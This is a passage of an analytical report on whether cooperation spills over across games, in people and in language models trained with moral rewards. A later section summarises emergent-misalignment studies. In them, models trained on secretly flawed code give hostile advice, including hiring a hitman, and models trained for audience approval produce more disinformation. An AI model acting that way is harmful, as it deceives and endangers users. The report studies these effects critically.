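where r₁ and r₂ are generosity's correlations with the two kinds of punishment. For trust this gives 0.12/1.07, or about 0.11, and for dictator giving it gives −0.02. Selective punishers are thus slightly more trusting than other people and no more generous.

The theory holds up better as an account of groups, though this means giving up the claim that the two halves of reciprocity, cooperating and punishing, are inseparable within a person. In the 16 cities, groups that punished low contributors more heavily contributed more in later rounds than other groups that had started at the same level. People also punished free-riders more severely in countries with stronger norms of civic cooperation. If norms affect everyone in a society, cooperation and the punishment of selfishness can rise together even though the most generous individuals aren't the most willing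 to punish. Peysakhovich and Rand's finding that rules favouring cooperation increased both would fit this account, if it is not a side effect of the order in which people played. Some members of a group can also contribute while others punish free-riders.

### What a decision to punish predicts

None of these measures of punishment predicts well whether the punisher will cooperate. By the median rule from the first section, a person who spends more than the median on punishing the selfish has only about a 51% chance of also giving more than the median in the dictator game.

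People who punish the selfish are more likely to punish in other situations too, including punishing the generous. About half of the Americans who punished the selfish trustee also punished the generous trustor, while hardly anyone who spared the trustee did. Ultimatum refusals were also associated with the punishing decisions in the original phenotype research, although the impunity game suggests that many refusals have little to do with punishment. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, people refuse offers because they dislike having less than others, but this dislike predicts neither bystanders' punishment of the selfish (0.04) nor giving (−0.04).

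Forecasting how well a group will cooperate is a separate problem, and punishment helps with it if researchers record who is punished. Among groups with the same starting contributions, each extra point of average punishment was associated with later contributions about 0.5 tokens higher when the people punished had contributed less than the punisher, and about 2.2 tokens lower when they had contributed as much or more.

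## Moral policies trained on the prisoner's dilemma and tested on other games

Researchers have far more control over the experience of an artificial agent than over that of a person, who comes to a twenty-minute experiment with a lifetime of both cooperation and defection. They can train identical copies of a language model with different rewards and attribute consistent differences in later behaviour to those rewards. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) did this in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* to test whether moral behaviour learned in the prisoner's dilemma carries over to games with other payoffs.

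Tennant and colleagues wanted an alternative to the usual way of giving values to language models, in which people compare pairs of answers and the training procedure infers their preferences. Collecting the comparisons is expensive, and the resulting values are never written down. The researchers instead replaced or supplemented the game's payoffs with intrinsic moral rewards, which score an agent by a stated moral rule or aim. They hoped that explicit rewards would help prevent goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues an aim that matched the intended one only in training.

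The rewards came from *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), in which the same three researchers trained much simpler agents separately on a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and a version of chicken. Agents that followed a moral rule and agents that maximised the two players' total earnings both learned to cooperate in every game. With the payoffs used, cooperating raised the total whatever the partner did, so the results could not show whether an agent was maximising the total or simply cooperating, a distinction that games in the later experiment could test.

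### One game and four rewards

The researchers fine-tuned Gemma2-2b-it, an openly available Google model with about two billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They chose a model much smaller than the leading ones because many agents in practical use will have to run efficiently on individual devices.

In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 3 points each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator earns 0. Cooperating therefore always lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the partner's by 3.

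The researchers gave the model a short description of a game with another agent, a table of the payoffs, and a sentence about what each player had done and earned in the previous round. They called the two actions action1 and action2 and never mentioned cooperation or the prisoner's dilemma, so that the model could not rely on what it had already learned about that game. They then asked which action the model would take "in order to achieve the highest possible score in points", and it had to reply with only the action's name. They asked every agent this question, including those they rewarded for something other than a high score.

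In the main experiments, the partner played tit-for-tat. Training lasted 1,000 episodes of five rounds each, and every episode began with a random pair of previous moves. The agent lost 6 points for any answer other than the two names. The researchers trained five agents with each of the rewards below.

| Reward | What the agent receives for a round | Gain from cooperating if the partner has just cooperated | Gain from cooperating if the partner has just defected |
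|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Own payoff | −1 | −1 |
| Rule-based | −3 for defecting if the partner has just cooperated, otherwise 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Utilitarian | Own payoff + partner's payoff | 2 | 2 |
| Combined | Own payoff, minus 3 for defecting if the partner has just cooperated | 2 | −1 |

Tennant and colleagues call the rule-based reward deontological, after the ethical tradition that judges actions by duties and norms. The norm here is "do not defect against a cooperator".

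The last two columns, calculated from the payoffs, show how much more reward an agent gets in the current round by cooperating instead of defecting. The utilitarian reward is the pair's total points. If the partner cooperates, the total is 6 when the agent cooperates and 4 when it defects. If the partner defects, the total is 4 when the agent cooperates and 2 when it defects. Cooperating adds 2 points in both cases, so an agent that always cooperates gets the highest utilitarian reward available in every round without reading the payoffs or the partner's last move. With the combined reward, the best choice in any single round is to copy the partner's last move, which is tit-for-tat.

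### What the agents learned in training

The agents learned roughly what the table implies. The selfish agents defected, the utilitarian ones reached mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat, and the rule-based ones almost never defected against a partner who had just cooperated. Agents with the combined reward also learned not to defect against such a partner, but they cooperated only about half the time overall. Two tit-for-tat players who start from random moves would also cooperate about half the time on average, because their first moves determine whether they cooperate forever, defect forever or take turns cooperating.

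The rule-based agents also cooperated more than their reward required. After their partner defected, their reward was zero whatever they did, so it gave them no incentive to forgive. They may have had little practice responding to defection. If an agent always cooperates with a tit-for-tat partner, the partner's last move is a defection in only one round in five on average, and these defections come from the random starting moves.

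The researchers also trained pairs of models against each other. The selfish and rule-based agents behaved much as before, while the utilitarian and combined ones defected slightly more.

### Why the selfish agents defected against tit-for-tat

A selfish player who repeatedly plays against tit-for-tat should normally cooperate. Over five rounds, if the partner begins by cooperating, always cooperating earns 15 points (5 × 3), while always defecting earns 8 (4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1).

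Tennant and colleagues describe steady defection as a Nash equilibrium against tit-for-tat, meaning that neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. Mutual defection is an equilibrium of a single round. In repeated play, steady defection is a poor reply to tit-for-tat unless the future counts for very little. If each round counts δ times as much as the one before it, cooperating forever earns more than defecting forever when

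3/(1 − δ) > 4 + δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ > 1/3. In their 2023 experiments, Tennant and colleagues had set δ at 0.9. At that value, steady cooperation with tit-for-tat would be worth 30 points and steady defection 13.

The most likely explanation is that training rewarded each answer separately. The researchers used the TRL software library, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a reward function that rates a generated response with a single value. The published reward formulas include only the points from the current round. The main penalty for defecting against tit-for-tat comes one round later, when the partner retaliates, so it would not count against the answer that caused it. An agent trained this way earns 1 point more by defecting every time.

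The combined agents support this explanation, because they cooperated only half the time. If later rounds had counted, they should also have learned to cooperate steadily, since one cooperative move is enough to bring tit-for-tat out of mutual defection. Yves's 2026 grant proposal, *Beyond single agent safety*, builds on this work and lists assigning credit across rounds among the harder problems still to solve.

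The moral agents learned under the same limitation. In slides for the conference talk, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) describe utilitarian agents as choosing actions that maximise a long-term outcome in society. But the agents' reward covered only the pair's earnings in the current round, so if training rewarded one round at a time, it gave them no incentive to consider the long term. This makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, because cooperating is the best utilitarian choice over one round or a hundred. In another game, a utilitarian agent might have to give up joint earnings now to teach its partner something, and this training would not prepare it to do that.

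### Retraining selfish agents

The researchers also trained some agents on the selfish reward for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for another 500. They call this "unlearning", meaning a change in an agent's priorities, not the deletion of knowledge. This could help a company that discovers unwanted behaviour in a finished model and can still adjust it.

The retrained agents became more cooperative, even when two of them were learning against each other, but they cooperated less than agents trained only with the moral reward. Tennant and colleagues attribute the difference to the shorter moral training, 500 episodes instead of 1,000. That is plausible, but some selfishness from the earlier training may also have remained. To separate these explanations, they would need to test agents that received 500 episodes of moral training and no selfish training.

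In the later tests, the researchers describe the retrained agents as playing similarly to the purely moral ones, though with more moral regret. In a further test, some of the retrained agents showed a hint of leftover selfishness. When a prompt mentioned a game and the partner's last move but gave no payoffs, purely rule-based agents reciprocated cooperation more often than chance. Agents that switched from the selfish reward to the rule-based one instead reciprocated defection more often than chance, as purely selfish agents did. Those that switched to the utilitarian reward reciprocated cooperation, as purely utilitarian agents did.

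### Four new games

After training, each agent played five games for 50 rounds each against a partner that moved at random. The researchers renamed the actions action3 and action4 so that an agent could not succeed just by repeating a learned name. The table gives the agent's payoff first and the partner's second.

| Game | Both cooperate | Agent cooperates alone | Agent defects alone | Both defect |
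|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Stag hunt | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Chicken | 2, 2 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |
| Defective coordination | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

In Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. In defective coordination, players earn points only when they make the same choice, and both earn most by choosing the action the researchers label "defect". The label is misleading because defecting together harms nobody in this game. It refers to the action with the same number and position in the payoff table as defection in the training game.

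The researchers measured moral regret, the gap between the highest moral reward available in a game and the moral reward the agent obtained. They calculated it separately for the rule and the utilitarian aim, and adjusted the utilitarian figure for the different maximum totals in the five games.

Measured against the rule, the rule-based agents had very little regret in any game. Measured against the utilitarian aim, all the fine-tuned agents did better in chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma and worse in the other three games. The utilitarian agents had lower utilitarian regret than the others in most games, but they did especially badly in defective coordination. They almost always cooperated, regardless of what the partner had done or what the payoffs were. In a blog post about the paper, *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant (2024) says that rule-based morality generalised better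 than utilitarian policies in this implementation.

### Why the utilitarian agents failed in only one game

A random partner cooperates half the time, so if a player always cooperates, the pair's average total is midway between the totals for the partner's two moves. In the stag hunt, the total is 8 if the partner cooperates and 3 if it defects, for an average of 5.5. The last column gives this player's regret as a share of the highest total.

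| Game | Highest total | Average total, always cooperating | Average total, always defecting | Regret of always cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 5 | 3 | 17% |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 31% |
| Chicken | 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 10% |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 50% |
| Defective coordination | 8 | 1 | 4 | 88% |

These figures match the pattern in the experiment. Regret is lower in chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma and higher in the other three games, and it is highest in defective coordination.

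But much of this regret is unavoidable. No policy can predict a random partner's next move, so none can average more than 5.5 points in the stag hunt or 2.5 in Bach or Stravinsky. In those two games, an agent that understood the utilitarian aim perfectly would have had as much regret as one that always cooperated. Constant cooperation earns less than the best possible policy only in defective coordination, where it averages 1 point instead of 4.

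The failure in defective coordination follows from the training. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating always raised the players' combined payoff by 2. In defective coordination, cooperating raises it by 2 if the partner cooperates but lowers it by 8 if the partner defects. An agent has to read the payoffs to discover this, and its training never gave it a reason to read them. It resembles the habitual cooperator in the first section, who keeps cooperating in a version of chicken where defecting would produce more for the pair.

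Tennant and colleagues give much the same explanation, that training on a game in which mutual cooperation is best biased the agents towards cooperating. They also suggest that the utilitarian agents may have been unable to use the partner's previous move. That may be true, but it can't explain the poor result in defective coordination, because a random partner's previous move carries no information about its next one, and an agent that ignored it could still have read the payoffs and defected.

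The other three new games were weak tests of whether the agents had kept the utilitarian aim. Chicken would be a much better test if the partner always cooperated, because an agent with that aim would defect to raise the total from 4 to 5, while one that had learned only to cooperate would not.

### What low regret on the rule shows

A player breaks the rule only by defecting against a partner who has just cooperated. Always cooperating therefore gives zero regret on the rule in every game, even if the player doesn't know the rule exists. The utilitarian agents, for example, did as well on the rule as the agents trained on it, and Tennant and colleagues point out that full cooperation is a safe way to avoid the penalty.

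The rule-based agents' choices are more informative than their regret. The researchers report that these agents mostly defected after their partner defected but almost never after their partner cooperated. The agents still responded to what their partner had done when the actions had new names. This is fairly good evidence that a conditional policy carried over to the new games.

It is less clear that the agents learned the rule itself. The reward gave them no reason to defect after a defection. They may instead have learned something closer to copying their partner's last move, which follows the rule as a side effect. An agent could do this without knowing which action is cooperative, by finding the name of that move in the prompt and repeating it.

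Copying would also help explain why the rule-based agents seem to generalise better. An agent that copied a random partner would defect half the time. In defective coordination, the pair would then average 2.5 points in total, compared with 1 if the agent always cooperated. The copying agent would do better than the utilitarian agents on the pair's total, which is their own standard, without taking that total into account.

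The two rewards are also not equally hard to pursue in a new game. To follow the rule, an agent needs to know only which action counts as defecting and what its partner did last. To maximize the total payoff, it has to read the new payoffs and work out a new answer. The rule is easier to carry over because it ignores the payoffs, but for the same reason, following it can stop being moral when they change. Suppose two agents in defective coordination both start by cooperating and always follow the rule. Neither may ever defect, because the other has always just cooperated, so they earn 1 point each per round when they could both earn 4, even though their regret on the rule is zero.

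Bach or Stravinsky raises a similar problem. "Cooperating" there means going to the concert the agent prefers, and "defecting" means going to the one the partner prefers. If the partner "cooperated" last time by going to the agent's preferred concert, the rule forbids the agent from going to the partner's in return.

### Did the agents read the payoffs?

The researchers ran several checks on what the agents were responding to, with mixed results. When they renamed the actions to action3 and action4, the agents behaved much as they had with the original names. This rules out the simplest worry, that the agents had only learned to output one particular word.

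Swapping the meanings of the original names, so that action2 meant cooperating and action1 meant defecting, gave a very different result. The selfish agents had learned to answer action2 when it meant defecting, and they kept answering it even though the payoff table showed the new meanings, so they now looked very moral. If they had chosen by reading the payoffs, they would have switched to action1. The agents with moral training looked worse than before. Tennant and colleagues conclude that the model had attached meanings to the two trained names and could not reason about them in reverse.

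This result is also evidence against the rule-based agents simply copying their partner's last move. Swapping the action names also changes the name of that move, so an agent that only repeated it would have followed the rule as well as before. The trained names must have influenced some choices.

The new names may have worked because they preserved an order. In training, the cooperative action had the lower number and came first in the table, and this was still true when the actions were called action3 and action4. The researchers tested this explanation by rearranging the table without changing any action's payoffs. Reversing only the rows or only the columns made little difference. When they reversed both, the selfish agents chose the cooperative action as often as they had previously defected, and seemed more cooperative than the moral agents. Since neither change had this effect alone,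 the agents probably relied on a combination of cues about order. An agent that understood the payoffs would not have changed its behaviour, because the game was identical in every arrangement.

Other checks changed the wording of the prompt. The agents' choices were very similar when the prompt gave the payoffs in sentences instead of a table. Two further prompts gave no payoff values. One described flatmates deciding whether to clean, and the other named the prisoner's dilemma and told the model to assume the usual payoffs. Choices became more random in both, though the selfish agents still leaned towards defecting and the rule-based and utilitarian ones towards cooperating. This is some evidence that the effects of training extend beyond one prompt format. However, the lower-numbered option again stood for cooperating in the flatmates prompt, so the agents may have been favouring that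 number rather than choosing to help with the cleaning.

In one check, the researchers removed the payoffs and the story, leaving only a game with another agent and two numbered actions. Most of the fine-tuned agents still answered with one of the action names more than 80% of the time, and their choices resembled their play in the prisoner's dilemma. Without payoffs, they can't have been comparing outcomes. Tennant and colleagues suggest that the moral values may have generalized to anything that sounds like a game, but acknowledge that the model may just have learned to pick the first of two numbered actions. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Assigning the numbers at random in every training episode would have helped, because an agent could then have identified the cooperative action only from its payoffs.

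The test prompts may also have contained misleading information. All five published example prompts say that the agent defected last time while the partner cooperated, and that the agent got 4 points and the partner none. Those scores are correct only in the prisoner's dilemma. In defective coordination, for example, both players would have got nothing. The examples may be simplified illustrations, but if the real prompts had the same error, they gave the agents false evidence about the payoffs in four of the games.

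### What the researchers claim

Tennant and colleagues claim that intrinsic moral rewards can teach a language model moral strategies, that retraining can change a selfish agent's behaviour, and that certain strategies generalise from the prisoner's dilemma to other games of the same form. The evidence supports the first two claims well within this small setting. Agents that differed only in their rewards behaved very differently, and the retrained agents became more cooperative, though not fully.

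The third is also true if generalising means that similar choices appear in new games. The experiment is good evidence of what this report calls spillover, because training in one game changed play in others. It is much weaker evidence that any moral aim carried over. The researchers report that each type of agent made broadly similar choices in all five games, but the games reward different choices, so an agent with the same aim in every game should sometimes have behaved differently. For example, a selfish agent that expected a random partner should have defected in the prisoner's dilemma and "cooperated" in Bach or Stravinsky, where that choice earns it 1.5 points on average instead of 1.

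It is also hard to tell how much the training changed the model's original tendencies, because without fine-tuning the model rarely gave a permitted answer to the standard prompt, even when told to follow one of the two moral theories. The researchers could compare agents trained with different rewards, but had no usable record of how the original model would have played. They excluded the occasional training run in which the model never produced a permitted answer, which happened in about one in six of the early runs. They also tried other names for the two actions, including letters, digits and random strings, and kept action1 and action2 because these gave the most stable training and the most consistent behaviour, so the results might be less tidy with other names.

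The researchers acknowledge several limits. Their method requires someone to define a reward for each training environment, whereas human feedback can cover any subject people can discuss. The utilitarian reward also requires knowing or reliably estimating what both players earn, which may be hard outside a game. The rule requires remembering only the partner's last move, so it may be easier to use in practice, provided someone has decided what counts as defecting.

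Tennant and colleagues suggest training on other payoffs, more complex games, longer histories and situations described in ordinary language. Some later work has begun to do this, and *Pedagogical Games* reports that moral training on repeated public goods games carried over to quite different tasks.

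## Which kinds of training make prosocial behaviour carry further

Tennant and colleagues trained agents on a single payoff table. This changed how the agents played other games, but there was little sign that a moral aim had carried over. Other researchers have tried training with group games, worked examples of moral reasoning and lessons in plain language. Their results are hard to compare because some tests were much closer to the training than others. A new dilemma in a familiar format is close to the training, a different game is further from it, and a task that isn't a game is further still.

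### Group games and pairwise games

*Pedagogical Games* reports the furthest transfer of prosocial training. The researchers gave a language model moral rewards in purely numerical games, then tested it in interactive environments with unrelated content. Harmful actions fell by up to 35%, but only if the model had trained on repeated public goods games. Training on reciprocity between two players did not have this effect. The complexity of the games also had to match the model's ability, so a failure to generalise may only mean that the training game was too hard or too easy.

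The abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives the 35% reduction without a starting rate. If the model had acted harmfully 20 times in 100 before training, a relative fall of 35% would leave 13 harmful actions. Because the figure is "up to" 35%, it is the best result, and the others may have been much smaller.

There are at least two plausible reasons why the group game worked better. First, copying a partner's last move is not enough when group members contribute different amounts, so an agent may have to learn how its choice affects everyone. Second, the public goods game may simply have taught the model to give a lot, whereas reciprocity also involves withholding help from those who withhold it. A general tendency to give might reduce harmful actions even if the model never learned to compare payoffs.

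An agent that contributes to a shared pot may be trying to raise the group's earnings, or it may only have learned to give. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by sometimes setting the pot's multiplier below 1. At 0.8, each coin that one of four players contributes returns 0.2 coins to every player, so the group loses a fifth of the coin. An agent trying to raise the group's earnings would keep its coins, while one that had only learned to give would still contribute.

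### Worked examples of moral reasoning

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used worked examples instead of rewards. They fine-tuned two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 400 examples each. Every example described a sequential prisoner's dilemma with its own payoffs, went through the calculation and ended with the best choice. One copy learned from a selfish player's calculations. The other learned from those of a player with

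utility = (1 − κ) × own expected payoff + κ × own payoff if the partner used the same strategy

where κ was 0.5. The second term is a version of Kant's test of asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

Suppose two players earn 81 points each if both cooperate, but if the second player defects after the first cooperates, the second earns 90 and the first earns 34. A selfish second player would defect. If both players acted that way, and each was equally likely to move first, they would average (90 + 34)/2 = 62 points, compared with 81 if both cooperated. The Kantian term is therefore 19 points higher for returning cooperation. That outweighs the selfish gain of 9 points, which a player gets only when moving second after a cooperative first move.

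This design avoids two problems with training on a single payoff table. The payoffs changed between examples, which encouraged the model to take them into account. In most examples, the researchers also chose payoffs for which the intended preference led to a different strategy than alternatives such as altruism or inequality aversion would.

They then tested both copies on six versions each of the dilemma, a trust game and an ultimatum game. The table compares the copies with the original GPT-4o and 112 people from an earlier experiment by Van Leeuwen and Alger.

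| Decision | People | GPT-4o before training | After selfish training | After Kantian training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return cooperation in the dilemma | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Return money as trustee | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Offer an equal split | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Accept 15 points out of 100 | 81% | 54% | 0% | 2% |

Kantian training did not make GPT-4o more cooperative in the first two decisions, because it already cooperated almost every time. But training did make it more responsive to payoffs in the dilemma. In one of the six versions, two cooperators earned 45 each, while defecting against a cooperator gave the defector 90 and the cooperator 10. If both players defected whenever the other had cooperated, they would average 50, which is more than 45, so the Kantian test does not favour returning cooperation. Before training, GPT-4o returned cooperation at least 90%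 of the time in every version. After training, it did so 32% of the time in this version and always in the other five.

The trust game closely resembles the dilemma: once the trustor has sent money, the trustee chooses between an even split and a larger share, as the second player does in the dilemma after a cooperative first move. The selfish agent always took the larger share in the dilemma but returned money in 55% of trust games. A selfish player should never return money, yet the agent did so more often when keeping it earned 90 points (66–82%) than when keeping it earned 80 (24–40%). The worked examples had taught the model to choose selfishly in the dilemma but not to apply the same aim in the trust game.

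The ultimatum game is less similar, and neither the selfish nor the Kantian aim carried over well. Refusing the 15 points left both players with 10, so a selfish responder should have accepted, and Lu and colleagues say a Kantian player accepts any offer. Both agents nearly always refused. As proposers, they always offered an equal split. This made sense for the selfish agent, which had predicted that responders would often refuse anything less, but the researchers expect a Kantian proposer to make an unequal offer.

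Lu and colleagues also tested the agents outside these games, on dilemmas about self-driving cars and in a market with two sellers. Both agents approved of cars that save the most lives. The selfish agent became less willing to buy one when its own family would be at risk, while the Kantian agent's answers did not change, as the researchers had expected.

In the market, the Kantian agent charged less than the selfish one, whether the prompt encouraged collusion or competition. Lower prices are good for customers, but the Kantian formula should raise prices, because a seller that considers what it would earn if its rival charged the same price would move towards the monopoly price. The agent may have learned a general association with decent behaviour instead of the formula. That association could be useful in practice, but it would make the agent's behaviour harder to predict from the utility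 function its designers chose.

Fine-tuning still worked better than instructions. With instructions alone, GPT-4o cooperated often whether it was told to be selfish or Kantian, and it responded little to the payoffs.

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) also tried to teach moral reasoning, but with reinforcement learning on written dilemmas. They argue that the new games used by Tennant and colleagues were too similar to the training game to establish generalisation. But their own test was at least as close to the training, since they trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on 119 two-option dilemmas and tested it on 50 others from the same collection. They rewarded the model for choosing the option that another language model had labelled as matching a moral theory, and for using words associated with that theory.

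The utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and the score for duty-based ethics from 0.207 to 0.657. Training on virtue ethics, which asks what a good character would do, brought no improvement. These scores exaggerate the change in the model's choices, because An and Du converted the rates of agreement with the three theories into shares:

score = exp(agreement with one theory / τ) / sum of the same term for all three theories

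The formula magnifies differences more when τ is smaller. If τ were 0.1, for example, a model that agreed with the utilitarian label in 70% of dilemmas and with the other two labels in 30% each would score 0.965. An and Du also reported each model's best score on the test dilemmas at any point in training, which favours scores that were high by chance. The duty-based score peaked halfway through training and then fell.

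The experiment is reasonable evidence that a small model can extend a moral theory to unfamiliar dilemmas in the same format. But it provides little evidence about prosocial behaviour, because the agent never had to give anything up, and the utilitarian answer to one dilemma was to kill a wounded enemy.

### Lessons in the prompt

A model can also carry lessons from one game to the next in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had groups of four models play a series of games that ended with a ten-round public goods game with punishment. After each earlier game, another model wrote strategic lessons, which the researchers added to the prompt for the next game.

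The lessons lowered average earnings in the last game by 27.4%, from 211.7 tokens for groups that played only that game to 153.6 for groups that went through the full series. The early games included very short prisoner's dilemmas, in which defecting is the sensible choice, and the lessons encouraged agents to expect betrayal later too. Madmoun and Lahlou call this "learned pessimism" and found it in 62% of the reasoning they examined.

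They then kept the games but replaced the lessons with neutral advice such as "Consider your options carefully". Average earnings rose to 251.1, and pessimistic reasoning almost disappeared. Playing the early games therefore did not cause the damage. Only the advice passed from one game to the next, so agents given neutral advice began the last game with no record of the earlier ones.

Agents given the neutral lessons earned 19% more than groups that had played only the last game, so even neutral lessons may have affected the outcome. But payoffs are a poor measure of generosity here. The recorded cooperation rate was 0% with both the strategic and the neutral lessons, so part of the gap in earnings may come from the cost of punishment.

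These models had only a text summary of earlier games, whereas people in the spillover experiments remembered the games they had played. Deleting the summary would remove the effect. The experiment is useful for anyone who gives an agent written memories, but it can't show whether training the weights on the same games would have the same result. Madmoun and Lahlou leave that question and the study of series that begin with cooperative games for future work.

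Playing social dilemmas has also affected other models differently. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B scored lower on five of six prosocial traits after playing, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen2.5-72B scored lower on three and higher on two.

### Building in an aim instead of a habit

Designers can avoid the problem of teaching an aim through examples by writing it into the agent. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, did this with a simulated player called the Bayesian Reciprocator. With one partner, its utility is

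own payoff + partner's payoff × probability that the partner has the same utility function

The player starts with this probability at 50% and updates it after each action it observes. Suppose it can give up 1 point so that a partner gains 3. It helps if the probability is above 1/3, so it begins by helping. Under the researchers' assumptions about other players and accidental moves, if the partner refuses to help in the first round, the probability falls to about 2.5% and the player stops helping. If the partner helps, the probability rises only to about 66%, because an unconditional altruist would have helped too.

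The Bayesian Reciprocator played randomly generated games that never repeated, with different costs, benefits and numbers of options. A rule such as tit-for-tat can't be applied to these games because no action has a fixed label of "cooperate", so the Bayesian Reciprocator instead computes each choice from the payoffs. In simulations where successful types of player became more common, it became the most common type when partners interacted at least three times. It also succeeded in one-off encounters if others could watch, though selfish players won when observers misread about 7.5% or more of the actions.

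This is the clearest case of one aim producing suitable behaviour across many games, but the aim was not learned. The player knows everyone's payoffs, the possible types of partner and how often accidents happen. A language model trained on games has to learn something equivalent from examples, and in unfamiliar situations it may fail to identify who gains or loses. The aim is also narrower than general kindness, because the player values others' earnings only to the extent that it believes they share its utility function.

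### How far harmful behaviour spreads

Harmful training has produced much larger changes in behaviour unrelated to the training task. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with code whose security flaws were not disclosed. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% before. For example, it advised a user who was tired of her husband to hire a hitman. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers call this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour at odds with what a model's developers intend.

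In their control experiments, models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the important factor is the intent implied by the examples, since secretly giving someone dangerous code implies malice in a way that providing it on request does not.

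*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) also describes its results as emergent misalignment, but its test was much closer to the training. El and Zou had two small models write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts, and trained them on the versions that a simulated audience preferred. False or harmful content increased in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm. The largest relative increase was in disinformation in one model's social media posts, which rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79%. In the other model's posts, disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

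El and Zou tested the models on new products, candidates and news stories, but only within the same three tasks they were trained on. If exaggeration wins customers, the training rewards it directly, so a model doesn't need to generalise to exaggerate more. The experiment is good evidence that competition can reward dishonesty, but it doesn't test whether a model that has learned to mislead customers would also cheat a partner in a trust game.

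### Do helpful and harmful behaviour spread in the same way?

If models generalize from the intent that their training examples imply, consistently kind examples should make a model kinder elsewhere. This may be harder to achieve with games, because choosing "action1" doesn't look kind to a model that ignores the payoffs. That would fit the weak evidence that the agents trained by Tennant and colleagues had a moral aim. The Kantian agent's training examples did include explicit moral reasoning, which might explain why it behaved decently in the pricing test without following its formula.

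Researchers disagree about why harmful training spreads. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes earlier work that found a shared internal pattern in models trained on different harmful tasks. On this account, general misalignment is a more stable solution for training to find than a habit limited to one task. If helpfulness has a similar shared pattern, training on one kind of generosity could strengthen many others.

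In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that a trained model's answers tended to be more harmful when the question was closer to the training data in the original model's internal representations. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, and they found no general direction of misalignment that transferred between models. When Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on number sequences with sinister associations, its answers were likewise most harmful when the questions had the same format as the training data.

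If distance matters as much for helpful behaviour, a game made of numbers should have little effect on tasks that look nothing like it. The 35% reduction in *Pedagogical Games* would then be surprising, and measuring the distance between its games and its test environments would help examine the disagreement. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause of the broad spread as still contested. It also reports that training on flawed code tends to make models seek control and violate privacy, while training on bad advice makes them give harmful recommendations. A single general tendency towards harm would not easily explain that difference.

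Even if helpful and harmful training generalize in the same way, the effects of helpful training may be less visible. GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to Betley's questions before fine-tuning, so helpful training could not have lowered the rate. Good examples may also teach a model less about what kind of assistant it should be. A well-behaved assistant would give helpful answers anyway, while a secretly harmful answer is strong evidence of something unusual. For the same reason, the Bayesian Reciprocator's beliefs change far more after one refusal than after one gift. Fine-tuning may not work like this kind of inference, but the comparison gives a reason to expect a similar imbalance.

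Good behaviour learned earlier also seems to offer little protection against later harmful training. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models whose initial training had made them less prone to misalignment still became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or extreme sports advice. Their final answers were about as extreme as the other models'.

A fair comparison of prosocial and antisocial training would start with behaviour that can move in either direction. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) offers a possible baseline. In dilemmas where both duty and consequences counted against harmful actions, its models endorsed those actions 22.3% of the time before fine-tuning and 44.3% after narrow training on antisocial behaviour. Researchers could train copies of the same models on equally narrow examples of generosity, matched in length and format,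 and see whether the rate falls by as much as it rose. They would also need a group trained on neutral examples, because fine-tuning can change a model's answers even when the examples have no moral content.

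## Whether a language model's choices in one setting predict its play in another

Even without moral training in games, language models differ in how they treat other players. Researchers can therefore test whether a model's generosity in one task predicts its generosity in another, as human studies do with people. Models are convenient subjects because researchers can give the same model thousands of decisions and start a new conversation for each game, so that one game can't influence the next.

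### Estimating preferences from imperfect choices

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave 15 preference tests and three games to Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8, which each have about 30 billion parameters. In the tests, a model made one-off choices, such as dividing tokens between itself and a passive recipient, or giving some to an environmental cause. In the games, it played one to five rounds with a scripted partner, and both players received 10 tokens each round.

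The first game was a public goods game. In the second, a collective-risk dilemma, players risked losing some or all of what they had kept if the group contributed too little. In the third, a common-pool resource dilemma, players chose how heavily to use a shared stock, which became less productive with crowding and could collapse from overuse. The players' choices could also help or harm the environment by a stated amount, which was never added to anyone's earnings.

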